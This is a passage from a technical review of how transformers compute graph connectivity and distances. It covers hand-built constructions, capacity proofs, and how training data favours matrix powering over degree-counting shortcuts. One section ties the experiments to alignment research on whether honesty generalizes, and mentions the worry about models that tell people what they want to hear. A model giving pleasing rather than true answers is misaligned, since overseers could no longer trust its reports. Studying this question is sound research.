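where n is the number of training examples. The estimate is low if the loss hardly rises when the weights move around.

Wang and colleagues tested whether training can recover from a large change to one matrix. They did not estimate the coefficient, which describes how much of the parameter space near a solution has a loss just above the minimum. A solution could have a low coefficient and still lie in a region that training never reaches.

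The definition also requires a local minimum, and in exact arithmetic the handwritten weights are not at a minimum, because larger constants would reduce the loss further. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) introduces a related volume measure that also works away from minima, so it would suit handwritten weights better.

### Training from random weights

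For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues generated graphs of 3 to 15 vertices, with equal numbers of each size and as many randomly chosen edges as vertices. They removed some graphs with short paths so that longer distances would be better represented. In this first round of training, called pre-training, the task was always to find the distance from vertex 1 to vertex 2. The input contained the edge tokens and one token that paired the target vertex with a special marker.

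Training ran through 9,600 batches in about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Wang and colleagues had at first used 16-bit numbers to save memory, which made training very difficult, and they took two weeks to find the cause. A training run can therefore fail for a mundane reason unrelated to the architecture or the task.

The loss fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. At first, the model gave the same average answer for every graph. Around batch 50 it began to get distance 1 right. Around batch 80 it began to get distances 2 and 3 right, and it soon learned to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues explain the first drop as the model learning to check whether the edge 1–2 is in the list. This order of learning is only weak evidence that the model learned BFS, which also finds short distances first. Distance 1 would be easiest for most methods, because the answer depends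 on a single token.

The final mean squared error was 0.0016. If every mistake were off by exactly one edge and all other answers were exact, that would be about one mistake in 600 graphs. The trained model differs from the handwritten one in almost everything except its width:

| | Handwritten, for 15 vertices | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | one per vertex, plus the answer token | one per edge, plus the target |
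| Layers | 15 | 11 |
| Heads per layer | 16 | 2 |
| Width | 62 | 64 |
| Weights | 37,200 | 550,433 |
| Mean squared error | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.0016 |

The two errors come from different mixtures of graphs, since the handwritten model's test graphs were not selected for long paths.

The handwritten weights don't fit into the trained model, but weights for a different BFS might. Each edge token could record which of its two endpoints the search from vertex 1 has reached. In every layer, two heads, one for each endpoint, would check whether the search has already reached that endpoint through another edge. Once the search has reached one endpoint of an edge, the feed-forward part could mark the other as reached too. Wang and colleagues did not write out such weights, and details such as normalisation would need care, but two heads and a width of 64 don't seem to rule it out.

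The number of layers limits the model on the longest paths. Wang and colleagues chose it to exceed the diameter of the input graphs, and it does for typical random graphs. But a chain of 15 vertices has a diameter of 14, so a method that advances one edge per layer would run out of layers before it reached the end.

### What a low loss leaves open

Wang and colleagues' size argument against memorisation would still hold if they counted graphs that differ only in the names of their vertices as one graph. Renaming vertices 3 to 15 doesn't change the distance from 1 to 2, and there are 13!, or about 6.2 billion, ways to do it. Dividing their estimate of 1.6 × 10¹⁸ graphs by this number leaves about 260 million. At 4 bits per answer, a table of the distances for these graphs would still take about a billion bits, more than 50 times what the model's weights can store.

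But a model can avoid memorising without using BFS. The transformer in *Spectral Journey* (2025), for example, found shortest paths with a spectral method, which places edges in a space where closeness reflects distance in the graph. Wang and colleagues tried to work out what their model was doing, but found it too large and complicated to understand. Their remaining evidence is its answers to new questions.

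### Questions that people can check and questions that they cannot

The new questions were the purpose of the project. Westover and colleagues credit the experiment to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, so it becomes unreliable when people can't tell whether an answer is true. One hope is that a model rewarded for true answers to easy questions will also give true answers to hard ones.

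Christiano discusses how to test this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). One example is a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. People who don't speak French could use a dictionary and a grammar book to train it to answer questions about French words and grammar. The question is whether it would then also answer truthfully about a sentence's tone, which they can't check. Another example is a model that plays Go and learns to answer questions about its games. In both cases the model already uses the relevant knowledge for another task, so the test is whether its answers reflect that knowledge.

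Christiano guessed that training on two kinds of question would not be enough to get good answers to a third. He thought success was more likely if people also rewarded plausible answers to the questions they couldn't check. *New paper shows truthfulness & instruction-following don't generalize by default* describes a benchmark for language models with 15 difficult shifts from training questions to test questions. The best method beat a standard form of fine-tuning by only 8%.

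In the graph version, large graphs stand for the questions that people can't check. The model first learns to give the distance from vertex 1 to vertex 2 in graphs of all sizes. During fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training, it learns to give the distance from vertex 1 to other vertices on a shortest path between 1 and 2, but only in graphs of 3 to 7 vertices. Westover and colleagues then test whether it can do the same in graphs of up to 15 vertices. They expected this to work because the model should already compute these distances on its way to vertex 2.

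The analogy with honesty is loose. Christiano worried about models that learn to tell people what they want to hear, but nothing in this training rewards a wrong distance that pleases people over the right one. Fine-tuning also left out any reward for plausible answers on large graphs, though one would have been easy to define, since the distances from a given vertex to two neighbouring vertices can differ by at most 1.

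### New targets and larger graphs

Fine-tuning took 100 batches, about 1% of the length of pre-training. In the results below, the square root of the mean squared error gives an idea of the typical error in edges:

| Test | Graph size | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets on the path, before fine-tuning | 3–7 | 0.5531 | 0.74 |
| Targets on the path, after fine-tuning | 3–7 | 0.0147 | 0.12 |
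| Targets 3–7 on the path | 3–15 | 0.1020 | 0.32 |
| Targets 3–15 on the path | 3–15 | 0.1451 | 0.38 |
| Any target from 3 to 7 | 3–7 | 61.44 | 7.8 |
| Any target from 3 to 7 | 3–15 | 47.06 | 6.9 |
| Any target from 3 to 15 | 3–15 | 72.87 | 8.5 |

The model's error of 0.5531 before fine-tuning suggests that the target token already had some influence, even though the target had always been vertex 2 during pre-training. A model that ignored the token and kept giving the distance to vertex 2 would have had an error of at least 1, because a vertex on the way to vertex 2 is at least one edge closer to vertex 1. Wang and colleagues describe the answers at this stage as little more than guesses, but the token's influence may partly explain why fine-tuning was so quick.

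For targets on the path, the model generalized fairly well from small graphs to large ones. Its error was 0.1020, about seven times higher than on the small graphs, but that would still mean only about one answer in ten was off by a single edge. The error rose to 0.1451 when the test included vertices 8 to 15, which had never been targets in training. This average also covers targets seen in training, so the error on the new ones must have been higher.

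However, the model had already seen large graphs and long distances in pre-training. Only their combination with a new target was new, so the test doesn't show whether the model could handle graphs larger than any it had seen. Generalizing to longer problems is often harder. For example, the language models in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* learned to find shortest paths and did well on new maps, but consistently failed on longer problems.

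The errors were enormous for arbitrary targets. Wang and colleagues were not surprised, because the model only needs the distances along the path from vertex 1 to vertex 2. This explanation fits poorly with BFS. A search from vertex 1 can't identify the vertices on the path in advance, so by the time it finds vertex 2 at distance 5, it has found every vertex at distances 1 to 4. If the model used BFS and fine-tuning had taught it to report the distance of any given target, it should have handled these other vertices almost as well as vertex 2.

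But the errors are too large to come from confusing one finite distance with another. In a graph of seven vertices, finite distances are at most 6, so mixing up two of them gives a squared error of at most 25. An average of 61.44 almost certainly involves the value 15, which stands for "no path" in the training results. Answering 2 when the correct answer is 15 gives a squared error of 169, which would account for the whole average if it happened 36% of the time. Fine-tuning never included a case with no path, because every target was on a path from vertex 1.

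The order of the three errors suggests the same conclusion. With targets from 3 to 7, the error was lower on graphs of all sizes than on small graphs alone, although large graphs have longer distances. This is possibly because the test chose targets without regard to graph size. A graph with four vertices has no vertex 7, so the correct answer for that target would be "no path". If every size and every target were equally likely, the target would be missing in 40% of cases for small graphs, 15% for graphs of all sizes with the same targets, and 46% for graphs of all sizes with all targets. The errors, 61.44, 47.06 and 72.87, follow the same order.

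The large errors may therefore mostly show that the fine-tuned model could no longer detect when there was no path. They don't measure how well it computed the distances to vertices that vertex 1 can reach by other routes. Testing only those vertices would be much more informative about BFS. If the model failed there, it may never have computed these distances, or it may have computed them without learning to report them. Christiano's question is about the second possibility, and telling the two apart would require looking inside the model.

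## Constructions that triple or double the reachable distance with each layer

Each layer of Wang and colleagues' handwritten search extends every vertex's reach by one edge. That rate is a limit when vertices can attend only to their neighbours, but *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) treats it as a limit on attention layers in general. In an ordinary transformer, any token can attend to any other, so a vertex's token can copy the set of vertices already reached from a distant vertex.

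How fast the reach grows depends on what the queries, keys and values contain. Suppose each vertex already has a list of all the vertices within r edges. Vertex i attends to vertex k if i's query and k's key have a vertex in common, and then it copies k's value:

| | Query of i | Key of k | Value of k | New reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten search | i's list | k's neighbours | k itself | r + 1 |
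| Copying lists | i's list | k itself | k's list | 2r |
| Comparing and copying lists | i's list | k's list | k's list | 3r |

The example layer in the first section doubled the reachable distance by copying lists, and the look-ahead in Ma and Sojoudi's deeper models also doubles with each further layer. Tripling is possible because, when each list covers r edges, the lists of i and k can overlap even if the two vertices are 2r edges apart. Since k's list extends another r edges, i can then reach vertices 3r edges away. The longest possible distance with 15 vertices is 14, which takes 13 layers to cover with the handwritten search, four with doubling and three with tripling.

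### Matrix powers from identity weights

Ye and colleagues use very simple weights to triple the reachable distance with each layer. They use a simplified architecture, the Disentangled Transformer, which has one attention head per layer and no feed-forward parts or normalisation. Each layer appends its output to the token's vector as new entries instead of adding it to the old ones. This preserves the earlier entries but doubles the vector's length with every layer.

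The input has one row per vertex:

h₀ = [I, A].

I is the identity matrix, whose rows are the one-hot labels of the vertices, and A is the adjacency matrix with 1s on the diagonal. Each layer computes

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) · h,

where n is the number of vertices and W is the layer's only weight matrix. The product h W hᵀ contains the attention scores for all pairs of vertices. Because ReLU replaces the softmax, the construction needs no resting place for attention.

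Now set W to the identity matrix. The score of two vertices is then the dot product of their rows, and since A is symmetric,

h₀h₀ᵀ = I·I + A·Aᵀ = I + A².

Multiplying this by h₀ and dividing by n gives two new blocks, which the layer appends:

h₁ = [I, A, (I + A²)/n, (A + A³)/n].

The readout adds up the four blocks:

output = (1 + 1/n)(I + A) + (A² + A³)/n.

No term is negative, so the terms can't cancel. The output is therefore positive for exactly the same pairs of nodes as A³, those at distance at most 3. The model classifies a pair as connected if the output for that pair is positive.

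In the second layer, the scores contain the square of A³, which is A⁶, and multiplying by the A³ block gives A⁹. If the highest power entering a layer is m, the highest power leaving it is 2m + m = 3m, so L layers reach A^(3^L).

For the path 1–2–3–4–5, the first row is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) in A, (2, 2, 1, 0, 0) in A² and (4, 5, 3, 1, 0) in A³. The one-layer model's output for vertex 1 is (3.6, 2.6, 0.8, 0.2, 0), so it connects vertex 1 to vertices 2, 3 and 4 but misses vertex 5, which is four edges away. All other pairs are at most three edges apart, so 1 and 5 are the only pair the model gets wrong, and a second layer would connect them.

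These weights work only for undirected graphs. Suppose a directed graph has an edge from vertex 1 to vertex 2 and another from vertex 3 to vertex 2. The rows of 1 and 3 overlap at vertex 2, so the model connects 1 to 3, although no path leads from either to the other.

### Why nonnegative weights can't go further

Other weights would connect 1 and 5 in a single layer. If every entry of W were 1, every vertex would attend to every other and the model would label all pairs connected. This is correct for the path but wrong for any disconnected graph. Ye and colleagues prove that no choice of nonnegative weights avoids both kinds of error on every graph. Any L-layer model of this type fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1, provided that n is at least (7/3) · 3^L + 2. This minimum is 9 vertices for one layer and 23 for two. They call 3^L the model's capacity, the largest diameter at which some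 choice of weights gets every graph right.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the model gives a positive attention score to a pair of unconnected vertices in some graph. Each entry of the input [I, A] depends on at most two vertices, and each later entry comes from at most three entries in the previous layer, so this false score depends on at most 4 · 3^(L−1) vertices. Ye and colleagues build a new graph that keeps only the edges that produce the false score and joins 3^L + 2 of the remaining vertices into a chain. The model still gives the false score on this graph because its weights are nonnegative, so nothing can cancel the score. The chain only gives the graph the required diameter.

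In the second case, the model never gives a positive score to unconnected vertices. On a graph without edges, each column of h is then non-zero in only one row, so it can be labelled with that row's vertex. For i to attend to k, both must have a positive entry in columns with the same label a. If the labels could differ, i and k could be in separate components, and the model would give a positive score to unconnected vertices. Vertex i then copies k's entry in a column labelled j. By induction, the distances from i to a, from a to k and from k to j are each at most 3^(L−1), so i and j are at most 3^L edges apart. The model must therefore miss any pair that is 3^L + 1 edges apart.

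The theorem does not cover negative weights, which could cancel a false score, or feed-forward parts, which can perform much of the computation in other constructions.

### Trained models at the same limit

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer models on random 24-vertex graphs and three-layer models on random 64-vertex graphs, without requiring nonnegative weights. On new graphs of the same kind, the two-layer models were over 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 edges apart, and the three-layer models for pairs up to 27 edges apart. Beyond these distances they were unreliable. A standard two-layer transformer, with feed-forward parts and normalisation, had the same limit of 9 edges. So the limit seems to apply to some trained models that the theorem doesn't cover.

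But pairs at a finite distance are all connected, so a model that always answered "connected" would get them all right. High accuracy up to distance 9 is therefore weak evidence that a model computes matrix powers. The drop after 9 is stronger evidence, since there is no particular reason to expect a model that only counted neighbours to fail there. However, the standard two-layer transformers in the first section failed on two chains of ten vertices, where connected vertices are at most 9 apart. Ye and colleagues attribute this failure to training on graphs whose diameter exceeds the model's capacity.

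### Logarithmic depth

If each layer multiplies the reachable distance, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the graph's diameter. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) derives this logarithmic scaling by showing that transformers can simulate parallel algorithms. In the Massively Parallel Computation model, many machines with small memories work separately and exchange messages in rounds. Attention can carry messages between any two tokens, so a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate R rounds. A known parallel algorithm finds the connected components of a graph in about log D rounds, where D is the largest diameter of any component, so a transformer can find them with O(log D) layers.

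The input is a list of edges, and the width can be much smaller than in Ye and colleagues' construction. For an input of length N, a width of N^ε is enough for any fixed ε above zero. However, the proof lets the part of each layer that works on single tokens compute any function, so it is far from giving weights that someone could write down.

Sanford and colleagues also show that a parallel computer can simulate an L-layer transformer in O(L) rounds. A much shallower transformer for connectivity would therefore give a much faster parallel algorithm. Under the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, no such algorithm exists, because machines with limited memory need on the order of log N rounds to tell one cycle of N vertices from two cycles of N/2. If the conjecture is true, transformers whose total width across heads stays well below D need on the order of log D layers, a lower bound that has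 not been proved without it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a more concrete construction, which also works for directed graphs. It has one token for each of the n² entries of the adjacency matrix and another n³ blank tokens as working space. The token for a pair (i, j) records whether j is within 2^ℓ steps of i, starting with ℓ = 0. Doubling the distance takes two layers:

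1. The blank token for (i, k, j) looks up the pairs (i, k) and (k, j) and records whether both are within 2^ℓ steps.
2. The token for (i, j) checks whether any k succeeded. If so, j is within 2^(ℓ+1) steps of i.

The same two layers repeat, so the weights don't depend on the size of the graph. Another 18 layers mainly work out which pair or triple each token stands for, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers on a graph with n vertices. For 15 vertices that is 26 layers, while the handwritten search needs 15. The construction uses fewer layers than the search only from about 30 vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. But a graph with 2.1 billion vertices would require about 10²⁸ blank tokens, so the practical obstacle is the number of tokens rather than the number of layers.

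They also explain why the depth has to grow. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially growing width can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using gates that count their inputs. Most complexity theorists believe that connectivity is outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

They trained models to track a running product of permutations, not to decide connectivity. Handling sequences twice as long took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in one of their constructions for such tasks.

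Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on something closer to a graph search. In their k-hop task, the model reads a string of letters, finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. It repeats this k times. In the string baebcabebdea, the first hop from the final a leads to a b, and the second leads to c. This is like following a path in a graph where each vertex has only one outgoing edge. A hand-built transformer can complete the k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers by doubling the length of its jumps.

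The trained models followed the same rule. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the intermediate jumps in the construction. Gradient descent can therefore find a doubling solution, at least when there are no branches to track. Each model was trained on every k from 0 to 16, which may have helped, because the answers for small k are the intermediate results for larger k.

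### Width in place of depth

The one-versus-two-cycle problem is hard only for narrow models. Yehudai and colleagues solve it with two layers and a width proportional to n. The graph has n edges, so attention can collect them all in one token, and the feed-forward part can then determine whether they form one cycle or two.

A general graph can have on the order of n² edges, too many for one token of that width. Yehudai and colleagues outline a solution that uses linear sketches, random projections that compress each row of the adjacency matrix to a few numbers but still determine connectivity with high probability. Together, the sketches fit in a token of width about n log³ n. A fixed number of layers is then enough, but the feed-forward part has to run an entire connectivity algorithm. This is consistent with the 3^L limit because Ye and colleagues' simplified model has no feed-forward parts,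 and with the belief that connectivity is outside TC⁰ because the theorem about TC⁰ doesn't allow feed-forward parts that compute arbitrary functions.

Yehudai and colleagues also compute matrix powers, but more slowly than Ye and colleagues. Their attention weights approximate A itself, so each vertex copies its neighbours' rows and the power rises by one per layer. This gives the exact number of walks, which is useful for counting cycles but is more information than connectivity requires.

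Extra layers can't always make up for a lack of width. To detect whether a directed graph has two vertices with edges in both directions, a transformer that reads adjacency rows needs

width × precision × heads × layers

to grow at least in proportion to n. If the width is only √n and the precision and number of heads grow slowly, the number of layers must grow almost as fast as √n. This bound depends on no conjecture, but it does depend on the input format.

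In an experiment on connectivity in graphs of 100 vertices, Yehudai and colleagues compared models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. Accuracy was about the same for all of them, and the shallow models were much faster to train and run. Since one layer did about as well as ten, the test may not require following long paths. In many kinds of random graph, for example, a disconnected graph usually contains a vertex without edges, which a model can detect in a single layer.

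### From connectivity to distance

A positive entry after L layers of tripling means only that the distance is at most 3^L. That settles connectivity if the diameter is no larger, but the distance is the lowest power with a positive entry. The loops keep that entry positive in all higher powers, so for connected vertices

distance(i, j) = the number of k ≥ 0 for which (Aᵏ)ᵢⱼ = 0.

Ye and colleagues' readout adds all the blocks together and loses this information. After one layer, a small feed-forward part could recover it. The highest powers in the four blocks are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every positive entry is at least 1/n, so the function

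1 − ReLU(nx) + ReLU(nx − 1)

is 1 if an entry x is zero and 0 if it is positive. Adding up the results over the four blocks gives the distance. On the five-vertex path, the entry for vertices 1 and 4 is zero in three blocks, so the distance is 3. For vertices 1 and 5 it is zero in all four, which means "more than 3".

This no longer works after two layers, when the highest powers in the eight blocks are 0 to 3 and 6 to 9. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 all give four zeros. After three layers, distances from 10 to 18 also all give the same number of zeros. The sixteen blocks allow only 17 different counts of zeros, but there are 29 possible answers, from 0 to 27 and "more than 27".

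The handwritten search avoids this problem by checking after every edge whether it has reached the target. It is faster to keep separate tables of the vertices within 1, 2, 4 and 8 edges, and then look for the largest radius that still misses the target. If the distance is 11, a radius of 8 misses, 8 + 4 reaches the target, 8 + 2 misses, and 8 + 2 + 1 reaches it. The largest radius that misses is 10, so the distance is 11. For 15 vertices, this takes three doublings and four checks, or about seven layers. But each check depends on the target, so finding the distances to many targets at once takes more memory.

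Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, also find a gap between undirected connectivity and shortest paths. Their transformers need a number of layers proportional to log N for either task, where N is the total number of vertices and edges. A width of N^ε is enough for connectivity, but their construction for shortest paths has a width slightly above √N. Directed reachability is in the same harder class as shortest paths. They don't prove that the extra width is necessary, and they leave open whether blank tokens could replace it. Merrill and Sabharwal have since used blank tokens in this way for directed reachability, starting from a full adjacency matrix.

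Their proof that connectivity needs logarithmic depth again relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. A weaker result, which doesn't need the conjecture, is that a single-layer transformer can solve connectivity or shortest paths only if its width times its number of heads grows almost in proportion to N.

### Transformers against graph neural networks

Doubling and tripling depend on attention between distant vertices, but a graph neural network (GNN) usually passes messages only along edges. According to a bound by Loukas that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky restate, a narrow GNN needs a number of layers that grows like a power of N to decide whether part of a graph is connected.

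In 2024, Sanford and colleagues compared trained transformers with three kinds of GNN on GraphQA, a benchmark of questions about small random graphs. They trained the smaller transformer from scratch, while the larger one was T5, an existing language model that they fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy in per cent by number of training examples:

| Model | Connectivity, 1,000 | Connectivity, 100,000 | Shortest path, 1,000 | Shortest path, 100,000 |
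|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.8 | 83.8 | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| MPNN | 94.0 | 94.4 | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| GIN | 93.8 | 94.0 | 54.0 | 58.6 |
| Transformer, 60 million parameters | 92.9 | 98.0 | 57.4 | 97.1 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 98.4 | – | 92.8 | – |

The best GNN beat the small transformer on both tasks with 1,000 examples, but the transformer was well ahead with 100,000, especially on shortest paths. (The paper's text puts the MPNN ahead there too, but its figures show the opposite.) GNNs seem to learn faster from few examples because they can combine information only along edges, which leaves fewer wrong methods to try.

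A lack of data explains the small transformer's poor first result on shortest paths better than a lack of parameters does, because the model scored higher than T5 once it had 100 times as many examples. Sanford and colleagues instead took T5's success as a sign that the task requires a very large model.

The comparison also provides little evidence about depth. Sanford and colleagues note that the benchmark's random graphs have very short cycles and don't resemble the large-diameter graphs that are hardest for GNNs. A GNN with a few layers could cover most distances in such graphs, so attention's theoretical advantage at long distances would hardly matter.

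## How training data decides between matrix powers and degree counting

Each layer triples the distance a transformer can cover, so two layers cover nine edges, the distance between the ends of a ten-vertex chain. Yet the two-layer transformers in the first section, which were almost perfect on new random graphs, failed on two such chains and on two separate cliques. Ye and colleagues trace the failure to training graphs whose diameter exceeds 3^L, the capacity of a model with L layers.

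### What the failed models may have learned

The failed models had plenty of data. Ye and colleagues trained them on a billion random graphs of 20 vertices, each used once, out of about 10⁵⁷ possible graphs. The models had one attention head per layer and a width of 512, much larger than the number of vertices.

A graph made of two ten-vertex chains has 190 pairs of vertices, of which 90 are connected. One wrong pair fails the whole graph, so a model can get most pairs right and still score near zero.

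The models must have learned to follow edges to some extent, because simple degree counting can't explain their accuracy. With an edge probability of 0.08, about half of all graphs contain an isolated edge, meaning two vertices joined only to each other. Each of these vertices has one neighbour, as does a vertex at the end of a branch in the largest component. Counting neighbours can't tell them apart, yet the models got every pair right in nearly every new random graph.

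A broader version of the shortcut fits the results better. A model could follow edges over short distances and otherwise assume that two vertices are connected if each has many vertices nearby. This is usually right in sparse random graphs, which rarely have two large components. Only about one training graph in 20,000 has two components of ten vertices each, but every graph in the chain and clique tests does. Ye and colleagues' analysis of the weights includes shortcuts of this kind, which they describe as higher-order generalisations of degree.

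### Splitting the weights into two parts

The names of the vertices are arbitrary, so renaming them should change nothing except the names in the answer. This requirement greatly restricts the weights. In the one-layer simplified model, each vertex's token is its row of [I, A], and the weight matrix W has 2n rows and 2n columns. It consists of four n × n blocks, one for each way of pairing I and A. If the layer treats all vertices alike, a block can only distinguish whether its row and column stand for the same vertex. It therefore has one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere else, and can be written as

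cI + bJ,

where J is the matrix of all 1s. With the four values of c in a 2 × 2 table C and the four values of b in a table B, the whole matrix is

W = C ⊗ I + B ⊗ J.

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the small table multiplies a copy of the large matrix. (Ye and colleagues write A instead of C, but they also use A for the adjacency matrix.) For eight vertices, this form reduces 256 weights to eight numbers.

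The two parts do very different things to the attention scores. The C part contributes

c₁₁I + (c₁₂ + c₂₁)A + c₂₂A²,

which is zero for any two vertices more than two edges apart. Multiplying by [I, A] again extends the reach to three edges. This is the matrix powering of the previous section, where C was the identity and B was zero.

The B part multiplies by J, which adds up all the entries in a row. Each row of I adds up to 1, and vertex i's row of A adds up to dᵢ, its number of neighbours plus one for the loop. The contribution to the score of vertices i and j is therefore

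b₁₁ + b₁₂dⱼ + b₂₁dᵢ + b₂₂dᵢdⱼ.

Degree counting depends on how many neighbours the two vertices have, but not on whether a path joins them. In later layers, the same operation adds up rows of higher matrix powers, so it counts walks from a vertex instead of neighbours.

In two cliques of ten vertices, every dᵢ is 10, so the product dᵢdⱼ is 100 for every pair, whether or not the two vertices are in the same clique. The corresponding entry of A² is 10 within a clique and 0 between cliques, so the C part easily separates connected pairs from unconnected ones. In two chains, dᵢ is 2 at the ends and 3 elsewhere. The product is therefore 4 for the two ends of one chain, even though they are connected, and 9 for two middle vertices of different chains. Any cut-off low enough to connect the ends of a chain also connects the middles of different chains.

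Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified model with nonnegative weights treats all vertices alike in every layer exactly when its weights have this form. If the weights start in this form, gradient descent keeps them in it, because renaming the vertices doesn't change the distribution of random graphs and the average gradient therefore has the same symmetry as the weights.

Their trained models started from random weights that lacked this symmetry and could be negative. The weights still converged to approximately this form in models with one, two and three layers. Nichani, Damian and Lee had earlier found similarly readable weights in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), where they trained two-layer models of the same architecture on a task with a hidden causal graph. One block of weights converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, and two others converged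 to the identity.

Training can reach the constructed algorithm without reproducing the handwritten identity weights. The entries of C can take many other positive values, and c₁₂ and c₂₁ matter only through their sum. But Ye and colleagues prove that if a nonnegative model respects renaming and reaches its full capacity on every graph, its weights contain no B part that affects the output.

### How the gradient acts on the shortcut

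For the theory, Ye and colleagues turn the model's output z for a pair into a probability of being connected,

φ = 1 − e^(−αz),

where α is a positive constant. The loss is −log φ if the pair is connected and −log(1 − φ), which equals αz, if it isn't. Suppose a small increase in B raises the output for the pair (i, j) at a rate Dᵢⱼ. The average loss then changes at the rate

α · E[ Σ Dᵢⱼ over unconnected pairs − Σ Dᵢⱼ(1 − φᵢⱼ)/φᵢⱼ over connected pairs ].

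The weights are nonnegative, so no Dᵢⱼ is negative. Unconnected pairs therefore push B down, and connected pairs pull it up. The push from an unconnected pair is constant, but the pull from a connected pair depends on the probability the model already assigns to the connection. At a probability of 0.01, the pull is 99 times as strong as the push. The two are equal at 0.5, and at 0.99 the pull is about a hundredth of the push.

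Training therefore has two phases. At first the model assigns low probabilities to connected pairs, so the pull dominates and both B and C grow. Soon the model assigns high probabilities to the pairs that are close together, and their pull weakens. In the one-layer experiment, the first phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps.

After that, C can keep growing, because it affects only pairs in the same component, so unconnected pairs contribute no gradient that would reduce it. How B changes depends on which connected pairs still have low probabilities. If the training graphs include pairs too far apart for matrix powering, the gradients from these pairs continue to push B upward.

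Suppose a graph consists of the path 1–2–3–4–5 and a separate triangle with vertices 6, 7 and 8. As on the path alone, a one-layer model with identity weights misses only the connection between 1 and 5. Increasing b₂₂ by a small amount β raises the output for 1 and 5 by 1.75β, but it raises the output for 1 and 6 by 3β, because vertices in a triangle have more neighbours than the end of a path. Summed over all unconnected pairs, in both orders, the downward push on b₂₂ is 112.5. The upward push from 1 and 5 is 3.5 · (1 − φ)/φ. If the model is already confident about all other connected pairs, the two balance when φ is about 3%, so this graph alone would produce only a weak shortcut.

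If all eight vertices form a single path, every pair is connected, so nothing pushes B down. Connected graphs beyond the model's capacity therefore favour the shortcut most strongly. Connected graphs within capacity also push B up, but only until the model is confident about them. A training set of only connected graphs would never discourage the shortcut, and always answering "connected" would be correct every time.

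A simplified case shows how the proportions matter. Suppose matrix powering handles all pairs within its reach and the shortcut adds the same amount to every output. Let m be the number of connected pairs out of reach and N the number of unconnected pairs. The push and the pull balance when

N = m(1 − φ)/φ, or φ = m/(m + N).

The shortcut then gives every out-of-reach pair a probability equal to the fraction of such pairs that are connected. This is a sensible guess for a model that can't follow the path. It disappears only when m is zero.

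Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, prove a similar result for a related model that uses neither softmax nor ReLU. After training, the model's output is a weighted average of a matrix power and a uniform table that ignores the graph. The weight on the uniform table is

δ/(κ + δ),

where δ is the average squared error that the matrix power alone would leave, and κ is the average number of components beyond the first. Longer distances raise δ and strengthen the uniform part, while more components raise κ and weaken it. Their proof requires positive, symmetric starting weights, but it gives the final balance directly from the distribution of training graphs.

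### What Ye and colleagues prove

Ye and colleagues' own theorem about the end of training depends on more assumptions. It covers only the simplified architecture, with nonnegative weights that start in the symmetric form, and uses the average loss over all random graphs instead of a finite sample. A small penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit, and each training step resets negative weights to zero.

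Under these assumptions, training approaches points where no small permitted change lowers the loss to first order. If the push on B exceeds the pull at such a point, B must be zero there. This condition depends on the final weights, so the training graphs alone aren't enough to check it. The theorem also doesn't give a proportion of long graphs at which the shortcut takes over.

A model without a shortcut may also fall short of its full capacity. If all the weights are zero, for example, B is zero too, but the model connects only direct neighbours. Ye and colleagues state that the final model connects vertices up to the full 3^L edges apart, but the lemma they cite shows only that it never connects vertices farther apart than that. Training examples at the full distance would help to close this gap, because if the model gave a connected pair an output of zero, the gradient on the weights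 that could reach it would be very large.

The theory is clearest for connected graphs beyond capacity, but these are very rare in the experiment it is meant to explain. A random graph of 20 vertices with an edge probability of 0.08 has, on average, about four vertices with no edges, and fewer than one such graph in a hundred is connected. Most of the training graphs beyond capacity must therefore be disconnected, like the path and triangle above. In these graphs, the pull from a few distant pairs opposes the push from many unconnected pairs, and the theory doesn't determine which is stronger.

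### Training only on graphs within capacity

If distant pairs cause the shortcut, removing them from the training data should prevent it. Ye and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model with capacity 3, using a fixed set of 4,096 random eight-vertex graphs with edge probability 0.2. They found the matrix of the form C ⊗ I + B ⊗ J closest to the weights, by averaging the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of each block separately, and measured how much of the squared size of the weights belonged to each part.

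With unrestricted graphs, the C part's share rose during training, while the B part's share rose at first and then fell. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the C part's share grew to nearly 100% and the B part's share never became large.

They then varied the largest diameter in the training data and tested the models on graphs with two separate chains:

| Largest training diameter | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
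|---|---|---|
| 2 | learned | failed |
| 3 | learned | learned |
| 4 | struggled | struggled |

A limit of 3 gave the best overall results, although it too worked only for a limited range of edge probabilities, from about 0.1 to 0.32.

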